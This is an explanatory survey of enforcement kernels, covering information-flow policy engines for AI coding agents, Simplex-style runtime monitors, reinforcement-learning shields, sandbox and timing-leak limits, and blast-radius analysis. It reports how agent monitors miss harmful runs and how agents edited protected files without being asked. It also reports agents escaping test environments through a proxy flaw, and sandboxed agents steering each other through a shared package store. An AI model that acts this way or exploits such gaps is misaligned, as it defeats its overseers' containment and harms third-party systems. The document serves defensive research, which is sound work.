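Cedar would have returned the same decision for the first and third commands. A Dogwood rule could refer to the copy in step 2, but if the agent copied the inventory through several temporary files, the rule would have to describe every copy. Sistla and colleagues argue that rules over event logs can track data through only a fixed number of copies, while a label can track it through any number.

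Tether also keeps a label T for everything the agent has read. Write σ(r) for the label of file r, and a ⊔ b for the least label that is at least as strict as both a and b. Then

when the agent reads r, T becomes T ⊔ σ(r);

when the agent writes to r, σ(r) becomes σ(r) ⊔ T.

An agent that has read a secret therefore passes the label on to whatever it writes, even if it rewords the secret first. Copying a file directly doesn't change T, because the contents never reach the agent.

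A command line shows little about what the command will do, so Tether runs the command and observes it. The command works on a temporary layer over the file system, and a proxy holds back its network requests. Tether records the command's system calls and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy allows all of them, Tether makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them. Tether checks each network request before releasing it, since nobody can recall data after it is sent.

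The policy language is part of Lean, and Sistla and colleagues proved several theorems that hold for every policy written in it. For example, adding a permissive rule can't undo another rule's refusal, and a refused action leaves all the labels unchanged. An owner can also state an *invariant*, a condition that must hold after any sequence of allowed actions. A language model then tries to write a proof or find a counterexample, and Lean checks the result. Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants for the policy they tested, including that secret data never reaches a host outside the local network.

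Lean runs the same definitions that the proofs are about, so Tether has no gap like the one between Cedar's model and its Rust engine. Sistla and colleagues suggest that a faster version could use a separate engine in a language such as Rust, tested against the Lean version, but this would bring the gap back.

The theorems cover the 11 kinds of action but not the translation from system calls. If Tether missed a copy, the label would be wrong even though the theorems still held. The developers tested the translation by generating chains of file operations with known results, carrying them out in randomly chosen ways and comparing Tether's decisions with the correct ones. The operating system, the tracing tool, the proxy and Lean's compiler are also in the trusted computing base.

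Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and 74 of the 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). In 50 of those 74, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, and the researchers consider these refusals correct. Another 17 involved commands such as a search through every file on the computer. Tether can't determine which of the files were relevant to the agent, so it treats the agent as having read them all.

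The researchers also gave the same policy to Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model judges each command. It stopped fewer of the harmless runs (3.5%) but blocked only 89.2% of the harmful ones.

These figures probably overstate Tether's performance. They cover only runs in which it could trace every action, which excludes runs involving background processes or databases. The researchers also refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so it might do worse on new tasks. Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. If 10 runs in 10,000 were harmful, a 4.7% rate would mean about 470 false alarms for the 10 harmful runs.

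The experiment doesn't measure task success, because a recorded agent can't respond to a refusal. A live agent might find a permitted way to finish its task, or give up. The researchers also give no figure for the added time, although they acknowledge that tracing slowed their experiments considerably.

### Conditions that are only probably true

Tether relies on sensitive files being labelled correctly, but the labels may come from a classifier that is sometimes wrong. Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the probability that an action breaks the policy and refuse the action if this limit is too high.

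In the main example, an agent uses a redaction tool to remove personal data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends the combined file to another company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2. The redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The combined file is sensitive if A is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if B is sensitive.

If these three events were independent, the probability of a leak would be

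0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

But the events may be dependent. Perhaps the tool fails only on the kind of data that A contains, so that A is sensitive whenever the redaction fails. The first route then has probability 0.1 instead of 0.09. If the redaction also never fails when B is sensitive, the two routes don't overlap and the total is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the owner wants to block any action with a leak probability of 30% or more, a monitor that assumes independence would wrongly allow this one.

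Finding the worst case exactly means considering every combination of true and false facts. With 40 facts, there are more than a trillion combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead keep track only of the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. They proved that this simpler calculation never gives a result below the exact worst case:

true risk ≤ exact worst case ≤ calculated limit.

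If the calculated limit is acceptable, the true risk is too, provided that the original probabilities are right and an attacker can't make the classifier or the redaction tool fail more often. The second assumption is a strong one when the attacker may have written the text being classified.

The calculation took an average of 221 milliseconds on one set of agent runs, 303 on another, and 1,927 on a set of more complicated problems from cryptographic software. In the main comparison, the method blocked every action it should have, and at least 98% of its blocks were correct. The researchers call this percentage "utility", but it doesn't measure how many tasks an agent would finish. They judged each decision against the exact worst case, not against real leaks. For the agent runs, they generated the classifier's probabilities at random and left out the larger cases, for which the exact calculation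 was impractical.

Long runs are a more basic difficulty. The researchers acknowledge that their upper limit on the probability that data is sensitive can eventually climb to 100%, even when every initial probability is small. Suppose an agent combines ten files, each with a 10% chance of being sensitive, and nobody knows how these chances are related. In the worst case, exactly one of the files is always sensitive, so the limit is 100% and the monitor has to refuse. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one file is sensitive would be about 65%.

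### What an event means

A policy engine needs a description of each action, and the description may leave out what matters. A tool call such as "refund $80 for order 12346" has a clear meaning, but a command that runs a script could do almost anything. Tether avoids this problem by observing system calls, but these show only that a program opened two files, not whether it used the contents of one to write the other. Tether assumes that it did, which prevents missed leaks but causes some of its false alarms.

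*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also enforces its policies on system calls, but lets the owner write rules in broader terms. The owner decides which permissions the agent has for each file, process or network connection. Scripts the agent downloads run in a sandbox and never have more permissions than the agent. A permission called "Visible" lets the agent refer to a password without reading it, so it can log in to a service without the password entering its working text. Rules can also depend on time, such as the familiar rule against sending data out after reading a secret file.

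A program then translates these permissions into rules for Linux's system calls. This is difficult because Linux often has several calls for one purpose. For example, a program can read a file with "read", "mmap" or "sendfile". Since "sendfile" also writes the data somewhere else, it needs permission for both reading and writing. If the table of calls left one out, the agent could perform an action that the policy forbids.

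Lu and colleagues describe ClawLess's policies as formally verified. An automatic solver checks that a developer's chosen permissions don't violate the general rules. For instance, it reports an error if a developer lets the agent run a downloaded script outside the sandbox. But no proof covers the translation of policies into system calls or the code that enforces the result. The design assumes that this code has no vulnerabilities, although they admit that software without vulnerabilities doesn't exist in practice. They report no measurements of speed or of how many tasks agents complete under these restrictions.

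Even with a perfect record of events, a policy engine can't check some facts. It can check that a refund is for $80, but not that the product was defective. Similarly, when an agent is allowed to edit a program, the system calls for adding a harmful line look the same as those for a useful change. Tether couldn't fully trace some benchmark runs, and Sistla and colleagues put 28.2% of those runs in this category for one benchmark and 22.1% for the other. They suggest adding a trusted classifier to judge the content, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier being right.

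### Mistakes in the policy

A common objection to policy engines is that they replace errors in code with errors in policies. An engine enforces a wrong rule as reliably as a right one, and a proof about the engine won't reveal the mistake. The usual reply is that policies are much shorter than applications and can be analysed by programs.

The reply is convincing for policies like those in AWS's examples, which are a few lines long and can be checked by a solver against every possible request. It is less convincing for a general-purpose agent. Tether's test policy has 24 rules and many lists of permitted files and hosts. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took security specialists about five years to develop. An owner can review seven invariants more easily than the rules and lists, and the proofs show that the rules satisfy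 the invariants. But the invariants rely on the initial labels, so if someone labels a secret file as public, the agent can upload it without violating any of them.

The default decision affects how people discover a missing rule. Cedar refuses any action that no rule covers, so a missing rule usually stops a task and somebody notices. Tether's test policy allows such actions, so a missing rule may go unnoticed until it causes harm, unless it makes the proof of an invariant fail.

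Language models now write some of these policies. In AWS's agent service, an owner can describe a rule in plain English and a model translates it into Cedar. The validator then checks that the rule refers to real tools and inputs, and the analysis looks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contain impossible conditions. The model uses any errors they find to correct its draft. AWS claims that this significantly improves accuracy but gives no figures. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that owners can also create time-based policies from plain English. However, Cedar's analysis doesn't cover the time-based conditions.

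These checks can't detect a reasonable rule that isn't the one the owner meant. An AWS sample translates a sentence that lets certain users transfer funds "when the amount is less than $10,000" into a rule that limits each transfer. If the owner meant to limit the total, the rule is wrong, but it still passes the checks because it refers to real inputs, contains no contradiction, and allows some requests while refusing others. To find the mistake, someone has to ask what happens when a user makes two transfers of $9,000.

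## Safety monitors for controllers too complex to specify

When a policy engine refuses a refund, the money stays where it is, but a car keeps moving after a safety monitor rejects a command, so the monitor needs a safe command to use instead. The monitor also has to predict what each command would do to the car. Restricting the controller's access won't prevent a crash, because the controller needs the accelerator and the brakes to do its job.

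### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in 2001, gets the safe command from a second controller. It has three parts:

- A complex controller drives the vehicle in normal use. Nobody has to specify or verify it.
- A simple backup controller can keep the vehicle safe, though perhaps slowly or uncomfortably. Its designers prove that it does so.
- A monitor checks the complex controller's commands. It switches to the backup if a command could put the vehicle in a state from which the backup couldn't recover.

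The monitor and the backup together form the enforcement kernel. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not change, add or delete any. When it finishes, a verified checker goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, even if a person rearranges the items instead of the fast program.

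A monitor usually can't check whether a steering command is correct, because nobody has defined the correct command. Sha's solution is to check what the command would do to the vehicle. The monitor rejects any command that might make the vehicle unstable and allows the rest, even though some may be incorrect.

Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Confidence in the secondary controller came from more than 25 years of use.

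Designers also have to show that faults in the complex controller can't corrupt the backup, that the backup always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault they have planned for. A kernel such as seL4 can help prevent corruption and delays, but it can't ensure that the backup's commands are safe.

### When a car has to brake

For example, a car might be driving at 20 m/s towards a fixed obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s². A monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds, and the backup controller brakes as hard as it can.

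A monitor enforcing the rule "never hit the obstacle" has to act before a collision becomes unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but which no controller can stop in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the car in *recoverable* states, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as those from which the backup controller can keep the system safe from then on.

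To find these states, write v for the car's speed, B for its braking rate and d for the distance to the obstacle. The car needs v/B seconds to stop, and its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels v²/2B. At 20 m/s, this is 400/10, or 40 m. The car is therefore in a recoverable state exactly when

d ≥ v²/2B.

If the monitor waited until d fell below 40 m, it would be too late. It has to allow for what the car might do before the next check. Let A be the car's maximum acceleration and T the time between checks. If the car accelerates fully until the next check:

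1. It travels vT + AT²/2 = 2 + 0.01 = 2.01 m.
2. Its speed rises to v + AT = 20.2 m/s.
3. It then needs (v + AT)²/2B = 20.2²/10, or about 40.8 m, to stop.

The monitor can therefore allow full acceleration exactly when

d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B,

which is about 42.8 m for this car. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the same formula for a train that has to stop before the end of the track it may use.

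Suppose the controller requests full acceleration 43 m from the obstacle and the monitor allows it. At the next check, the car is 40.99 m away and moving at 20.2 m/s. The controller requests full acceleration again, but accelerating again would now require 43.6 m, so the monitor switches to the backup. The car stops about 19 cm from the obstacle. If the monitor checked only once a second, it would have to block full acceleration at any distance below 69.4 m.

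The proof that this works is an induction. If the car is in a recoverable state at one check, it is still in one at the next, because the monitor either allowed only an acceleration that left enough room or applied the brakes. In *differential dynamic logic*, a logic for systems that combine software with physical motion, the theorem has the form

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)\*] Safe.

This means that if the car starts in a state satisfying Init, it stays safe however many times the controller (Ctrl) acts and the car then moves (Plant). Ctrl may choose any action that passes the check, so a single model can cover many controllers, as Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015) explain in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*.

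Researchers can also prove that a rule isn't stricter than necessary. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) does this for a published rule about the distance between self-driving cars, by showing that any shorter distance would allow collisions.

### A model of the world in the specification

The car's controller remains unspecified, but the specification now contains a model of the world. It includes the braking rate, the maximum acceleration, the time between checks and the laws of motion. The theorem is therefore conditional:

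for every controller U, if the world behaves as the model describes and the car starts in a recoverable state, the car never hits the obstacle.

If an icy road limits braking to 2 m/s², a car that starts braking from 20 m/s when it is 40 m from the obstacle hits it at about 15.5 m/s. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this road.

A faulty model can also make a dangerous controller look safe. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes a controller that checks only whether the car could reach the obstacle before the next check, and ignores the car's stopping distance. With the numbers above, this controller could let the car accelerate with 40 m left. At the next check, the car would have 37.99 m left but need 40.8 m to stop. The safety proof still succeeded because the model required the obstacle to be at least the braking distance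 away at all times. This requirement excluded every run in which the car came too close, including the crashes.

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, address the mismatch between model and reality by checking the model while the system runs. Their method starts with a model that someone has proved safe, and derives three monitors from it. For the car, they would work like this:

- The *controller monitor* checks whether the proved model permits the command. This is the distance check above.
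- The *model monitor* compares each set of sensor readings with the previous one. After t seconds at acceleration a, the speed should be v + at, and t should be at most 0.1. If the car brakes fully for 0.1 seconds and slows by only 0.2 m/s instead of 0.5, the model no longer fits.
- The *prediction monitor* checks whether the car would still be in a recoverable state at the next check if its motion differed from the model by up to a stated amount. If the car might accelerate by 0.5 m/s² more than commanded, this monitor would require 43.0 m instead of 42.8.

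If any check fails, the backup takes over. In practice, the model monitor also has to tolerate small differences, since no model is exact.

ModelPlex derives the model monitor from a logical formula that is true when at least one run of the model leads from the previous readings to the current ones. Evaluating this formula directly would take too long in a moving car because it involves loops and differential equations. A theorem prover therefore simplifies it in advance to ordinary arithmetic and proves that the original formula holds whenever the arithmetic condition does. The car's computer then only has to insert the readings. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose state the sensors can't fully observe.

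ModelPlex can guarantee safety only if the difference between the model and reality has a known limit. Otherwise, Mitsch and Platzer promise only the earliest possible attempt to reduce the danger. On the icy road, the model monitor could detect the weak braking within 0.1 seconds, but the backup controller would have to use the same weak brakes.

### Shields for learned controllers

*Reinforcement learning* trains a controller by trial and error, rewarding good results. The controller is often a neural network, and nobody can specify its behaviour in full. A *shield* is a monitor that replaces the controller's unsafe actions. It can also work during training, when the controller is still trying out bad actions.

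In an early paper, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues used runtime checks instead of proving the backup controller safe in advance, so even the backup could be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

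More recent shields can also limit the probability of an accident when an action has uncertain results. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers systems with a finite number of states, where the designers already know how each action affects safety. Its shield calculates the risk in each state and restricts the learner's actions accordingly. This guarantees that the probability of an accident stays within the limit during and after training, and the learner can still find the best safe strategy.

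This method needs a model before training starts. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates one automatically for small simulated worlds, such as a slippery path beside lava, so the user doesn't have to write or even inspect it. This is reasonable in a simulation, because the program that defines the world contains everything the model needs, but no such program exists for a real road.

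Another option is to learn from data which actions are safe. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) does this for one class of systems, linear Markov decision processes. It uses some of the data to extend the set of states it considers safe and the rest to certify the result. The resulting shield works with any learning algorithm, but its guarantee is probabilistic and holds only if the system belongs to that class.

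In Feng and colleagues' method, experts prove a shield safe with unknown quantities left in its formula, and the software fills in limits for them as it gathers data. Suppose a car's designers know only that its brakes achieve at least 4 m/s². The monitor must then require a distance of 53.0 m before it allows full acceleration at 20 m/s. If measurements show that the brakes achieve at least 4.8 m/s², the required distance falls to 44.5 m. Because the measurements are noisy, the limit could be wrong, so the method guarantees safety only with a certain probability. Their simplest example also assumes that the relation between commanded and actual acceleration never changes, so a limit learned on a dry road would be wrong on ice.

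### Monitors that intervene too early

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and his F-16 went into a dive. It fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS follows the Simplex pattern, and the pilot is the controller too complex to specify.

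Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". Putting collision prevention last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off, and they would then have no protection.

To find out when a recovery is unnecessary, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to decide that an Auto GCAS recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

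Monitors also intervene too early when their designers can't calculate all the states from which the backup controller can recover. For a complicated vehicle, the designers may be able to prove only a much smaller set safe, so the monitor takes over while the backup could still recover. One alternative is to simulate the backup's manoeuvre while the vehicle is moving, but longer manoeuvres make the prediction more sensitive to noise. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) also describes designs with several layers of backup instead of a single controller.

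The monitor also needs a rule for when to give control back. If it gives control back as soon as the vehicle is recoverable, the complex controller may immediately trigger another intervention, and control can switch rapidly back and forth. Auto GCAS avoids this by keeping control until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

Some monitors adjust the command instead of switching controllers. When the car is 42.5 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, full acceleration is unsafe, but keeping a constant speed until the next check requires only 42.0 m. A monitor could therefore reduce the acceleration to zero instead of braking hard. Adjusting the command gives a smoother ride but generally takes more computing power.

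### When no safe fallback exists

A car can usually stop as a backup, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it circle in a safe place. For spacecraft, they suggest a safe orbit. These backups need more assumptions than stopping does. For example, circling is safe only while the aeroplane has fuel.

A backup can also be dangerous if its information is wrong. If the navigation system is faulty, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore doesn't start a recovery if it detects a failure in a system it depends on, which leaves the pilot without its protection.

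In some situations, every available action leads to a collision. If a pedestrian steps out 15 m in front of a car moving at 20 m/s, full braking still leaves it moving at about 15.8 m/s when it reaches her. The usual proofs don't cover this case. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012), for example, requires its car to be safe only if the car starts in a state where braking would stop it in time.

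The designers could add pedestrians to the model, but they would have to decide how suddenly one can appear. If a pedestrian could appear at any distance, the car would be safe only if it never moved. A usable model has to exclude some sudden appearances, and the theorem does not apply if one of those happens.

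## What the unspecified part can still do

The theorem about the car's monitor doesn't cover a pedestrian who appears more suddenly than the model allows. But a system can also do harm when its theorem fully applies. Even if every proof is correct, the hardware and configuration meet every assumption, and the policy is the one its owner wanted, the unspecified part can still do anything that the enforced property allows.

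### Wrong results

An enforcement kernel does not stop the unspecified part from doing its own job incorrectly. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes an incident in which a drone's pilot sent a list of waypoints again and triggered errors. The pilot then uploaded a second mission, but the drone suddenly stopped following it and began to behave as if it were flying the first one. Its software had buffered the failed uploads, which the pilot assumed were gone, and processed them later.

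No component had exceeded its rights. The mission software is supposed to select the next waypoint, and it selected one from its own memory. A kernel like seL4 would have protected that memory, including the old waypoints, from other components. A separate geofence, like the helicopter's, could have kept the drone inside a permitted area, but the drone could still have flown the wrong route within it.

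### Harmful commands through permitted channels

The HACMS quadcopter accepted only authenticated commands, and a verified parser can reject malformed ones. Neither check stops what Amorim and colleagues call *stealthy attacks*, which use commands that the protocol allows. The researchers assume the attacker has taken over the ground station, so the harmful commands are both authentic and well formed.

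MAVLink, a widely used protocol for controlling drones, has more than 300 commands, one of which opens the parachute. According to the documentation for ArduPilot, a common autopilot, the drone must not be climbing when the parachute opens. Kim and colleagues, whose work the drone researchers cite, found that ArduPilot didn't enforce this condition, so an attacker could open the parachute during a climb.

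Another attack changes the drone's settings. The autopilot PX4 limits how fast a drone may pitch, or tip its nose up or down. The limit is 220 degrees per second by default, but the ground station can raise it to 1,800. Two other settings determine how the drone corrects its pitch in wind. When both were high, a pitch rate of 221 degrees per second made the drone crash. PX4 checks each setting separately, so an attacker can reach this combination through a series of permitted changes.

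Amorim and colleagues propose placing a monitor called DATUM in front of the flight software to check the order and values of commands. They use seL4 to isolate the network software, so that an attacker who takes over a network driver can't bypass the monitor. Someone still has to write a rule for each kind of misuse, and DATUM can't stop a harmful command that no rule forbids.

Policy engines have a similar limit. *LACUNA* (2026) notes that Cedar can restrict which resources a program can reach but can't constrain how information flows inside a permitted operation. For example, an agent that may read customer records and email customers can email one customer's address to another.

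### Corruption inside the compartment

In *Everything Old is New Again*, Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel (2020) found that some classic memory-corruption attacks work on programs inside a WebAssembly sandbox, even though common defences now stop them in ordinary machine code.

An operating system normally marks a program's constants as read-only and leaves gaps between some areas of its memory. WebAssembly's linear memory has neither protection. If a C program compiled to WebAssembly writes past the end of an array, it can overwrite text that the programmer believed was constant.

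Lehmann and colleagues built complete attacks for browsers, servers and standalone WebAssembly programs. In the browser attack, a web page used a faulty image library to convert pictures. A malicious picture made the library overwrite text that the program later inserted into the page. The new text contained a script, which the browser ran with the website's rights. The attack worked without the module leaving its sandbox, because the host had given it a function for writing to the page.

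Compilers can also add memory-safety checks inside the sandbox. In tests of MSWasm on small benchmark programs, doing this in software added runtime overhead ranging from 22% for basic bounds checks to 198% for full memory safety. Giving each library its own sandbox adds less overhead and prevents a bug in one library from corrupting another's data.

### Leaks through timing

Two programs that can't read each other's memory may still share a *cache*, a small, fast memory where the processor keeps recently used data. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains that a program's memory accesses change the cache, and that another program can detect the change by measuring time. A typical attack has three steps:

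1. The spy fills the cache with its own data.
2. The kernel switches to the victim, whose memory accesses push some of the spy's data out.
3. The spy runs again and times how long it takes to read each piece of its data. The slow pieces show which parts of the cache the victim used.

Suppose a secret key determines which table entry the victim looks up. If the table is spread evenly over 16 parts of the cache that the spy can tell apart, one observation reveals log₂ 16 = 4 bits of the entry's position. Repeated observations may reveal the whole key.

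seL4's confidentiality theorem doesn't rule this out. Heiser explains that the definition of a processor's instruction set intentionally leaves out timing, so a proof based on that definition can't cover it.

Cock, Ge, Murray and Heiser measured timing leaks on seL4 in *The Last Mile* (2014). They collected about 2,000 hours of observations of two channels, the cache and the response time of the encryption library OpenSSL over a network. They also tested defences, such as giving each partition its own part of the cache. The defences were highly effective on processors from a few generations earlier but weaker on newer ones, which also had new channels.

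Spectre, disclosed in 2018, made timing leaks a more serious problem for sandboxes. While a processor waits for the result of a check, it predicts the result and keeps executing. If the prediction was wrong, the processor undoes its calculations but not their effects on the cache. Sandboxed code can use a wrong prediction to read the host's memory and then recover the data by timing cache accesses.

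Swivel, a compiler framework for WebAssembly, offers two kinds of protection against Spectre. The randomised kind makes attacks harder, and it slowed benchmark programs by less than 10.3%. The deterministic kind is designed to eliminate the attacks, and it slowed programs by between 3.3% and 240.2%.

Operating systems can also provide *time protection*, which means clearing or dividing the hidden processor state that programs share. In 2019, Ge and colleagues described how to do this, and researchers are now trying to prove that seL4 enforces it. Sison writes that their proof relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software. Such a contract has to state which hidden parts of the processor affect timing and how the kernel can reset or divide them. The proof won't apply to a processor that violates the contract.

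### Refusal of service

Any component can stop doing its job, and seL4 does not make it answer its clients. The kernel can prevent one component from using up another's memory, and the version that controls processor time can limit how long each one runs. Heiser adds that researchers have calculated an upper limit on how long the kernel's own operations take, most recently for 64-bit RISC-V processors.

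In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) give the example of a flaw in ext4, a Linux file system. On Linux, an attacker could use the flaw to read every file or crash the kernel. If the file system were a separate component on a microkernel, the kernel would keep running. An application could also protect its files' contents by encrypting them with a key that the file system can't read. The attacker could still crash the file system, and the application would lose access to its files.

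### Privileged components that act for others

A confused deputy uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, after an incident with a compiler that had permission to write to its own directory. A user told the compiler to save debugging output under the name of a billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Capabilities like seL4's prevent this kind of attack, but they don't help if the deputy reads a message and then chooses for itself which object to act on. Willison (2026) reported a flaw that let untrusted content in a sandboxed frame make ChatGPT's main page insert HTML for it, which could expose users' private data. The frame had permission to send messages to the page, but the page's code mistakenly acted on them without checking where they came from.

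A deputy of this kind is a trusted component, even if its developers never thought of it as one.

### How far the harm can spread

The theorems cap all this harm, except for leaks through timing. An attacker who controls a component can misuse every right the component has, but no others. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk from an AI agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, known as the "blast radius", and an enforcement kernel limits the damage.

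To calculate the limit, draw an arrow from component X to component Y if X can send messages to Y, write to Y's memory, or write to anything that Y reads. Then assume the worst, that an attacker who controls X can take over every untrusted component to which X has an arrow. A trusted component stops the spread, because someone has verified that it passes on only permitted requests. For a compromised component C,

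reach(C) = C and every untrusted component that a path from C leads to without going through a trusted one.

For example, a shop's till might have five components: a loyalty-card program, a screen driver, a filter, a ledger of sales and a receipt printer. Only the filter is trusted. It lets the loyalty program add points to customers' accounts in the ledger but do nothing else there. The arrows are

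loyalty program → screen driver

loyalty program → filter → ledger

ledger → screen driver

ledger → receipt printer

Suppose an attacker takes over the loyalty program. It has an arrow to the screen driver, so the attacker may control that too. The screen driver has no arrows to anything else, and the only other path goes through the filter. Therefore

reach(loyalty program) = {loyalty program, screen driver}.

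The attacker can show false prices and add points to the wrong accounts, but can't record a false sale or print a receipt. If the filter had a flaw, the attacker could also use the path through it and might reach all five components.

The shop now buys a touchscreen so that the cashier can confirm sales by touch. A developer adds one channel:

screen driver → ledger

This creates a path from the loyalty program through the screen driver to the ledger and on to the printer. It doesn't go through the filter, so

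reach(loyalty program) = {loyalty program, screen driver, ledger, receipt printer}.

The attacker can now fake touch input, confirm sales that never happened and print receipts for them. The loyalty program has no new rights of its own, and the filter still works as proved.

| Where the attacker starts | Reach before the new channel | Reach after it |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty program | Loyalty program, screen driver | Loyalty program, screen driver, ledger, printer |
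| Screen driver | Screen driver | Screen driver, ledger, printer |
| Ledger | Ledger, screen driver, printer | The same |
| Receipt printer | Receipt printer | The same |

The shop could avoid the problem by copying Quark, which handles the user's input in a separate process that reads nothing from the other components. If a separate touch driver sent the touches to the ledger, no path would lead from the loyalty program to the touch driver, and the loyalty program's reach would shrink back to two components. Heiser illustrates seL4 with an even stricter layout, in which untrusted components connect only to a trusted one, so each untrusted component's reach is just itself.

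The same arrows limit what information can reach a component. No arrow leads to the loyalty program, so information about the day's sales can reach it only through timing.

These calculations give a worst case, since the attacker might never find a way to take over the screen driver. But they depend on a complete list of arrows, and it's easy to overlook one. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in a passage that Willison quotes, describes AI agents in separate sandboxes that changed each other's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared store of software packages. Each agent could write to the store and read what the others wrote, so it was a channel between them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a sandbox no longer gives complete protection if code inside it can communicate through an unfiltered channel.

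Verifying more components doesn't remove the need for this analysis. In the abstract of her 2026 seL4 Summit keynote, Anjana Rajan warns that the whole system may remain unpredictable even when every component behaves exactly as proven.

### Testing the idea on Linux's critical flaws

Biggs and colleagues estimated how much this kind of limit would have helped against real attacks. They collected all 115 Linux flaws that a public database listed as critical in late 2017, meaning they scored at least 9 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. In Linux, drivers, file systems and network code all run inside the kernel, so a flaw in any of them can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

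The researchers imagined an operating system with all of Linux's functions, built from separate components on seL4, and a bug-free application that needed the network, stored files and the display. For each flaw, they asked what an attacker could do to this application, and assumed the worst where the flaw's description was unclear. Two of the three researchers judged each flaw independently, and the third decided when they disagreed. Three flaws had too little information to classify, which left 112.

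| Result on the imagined system | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless to the application on any microkernel | 33 | 29% |
| Impossible only if the microkernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
| Attacker can only stop a service | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can read or change data through one service | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

An unverified microkernel would therefore have eliminated 29% of the flaws, and a verified one 40%. Altogether, 96% would no longer have been critical.

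One flaw in the 29% was in a driver for USB devices connected over Wi-Fi. An attacker could send the driver a packet that might run code with the kernel's full rights. Had the driver been a separate component, it could have communicated with the Wi-Fi software and the applications using it, but with little else. Only verification would have eliminated a flaw in how some Nexus phones managed memory pages. Every kernel has to manage these pages itself, so moving code out of the kernel wouldn't have helped.

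Even a verified kernel would not have protected one phone from a flaw in its touchscreen driver. The driver needed access to the I2C bus, an internal connection that also let it overwrite the phone's firmware. An attacker who exploited the flaw could therefore take control of the whole phone before the kernel started.

The judges came from the group that developed seL4, which is a good reason for caution. They published their verdict on every flaw, so others can check them, but they didn't report how often the first two judges disagreed. They didn't recalculate the severity scores, but reasoned that a flaw confined to one service can't take over the whole system and so wouldn't count as critical. But in 43 of these cases, the attacker could still steal or alter data, which may be all they want.

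The operating system in the study was also hypothetical. A real one would need new code to connect its components, and that code would have its own flaws. Biggs and colleagues assumed that the application protected itself against faulty services, for example by encrypting its files, and they acknowledge that this is a best case. They put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points. Some of their other choices make the result more cautious, such as counting any takeover of the display as harmful even though many applications don't need a display.

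The table also shows that most of the benefit came from dividing the system. Division alone would have made 95 of the flaws (85%) less serious, and the kernel's proof would have added the other 12. But the study counts flaws found in Linux. Attackers facing a microkernel would look for flaws in the microkernel instead, so the study may underestimate the value of a proof.

### Whether a sandbox is enough for capable AI agents

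In 2026, AI agents reached other companies' systems from test environments. In one case, they did so through flaws in a proxy that was their only permitted connection, according to Green (2026) in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*. In other cases, they did so because a misunderstanding had left internet access on, according to Willison.

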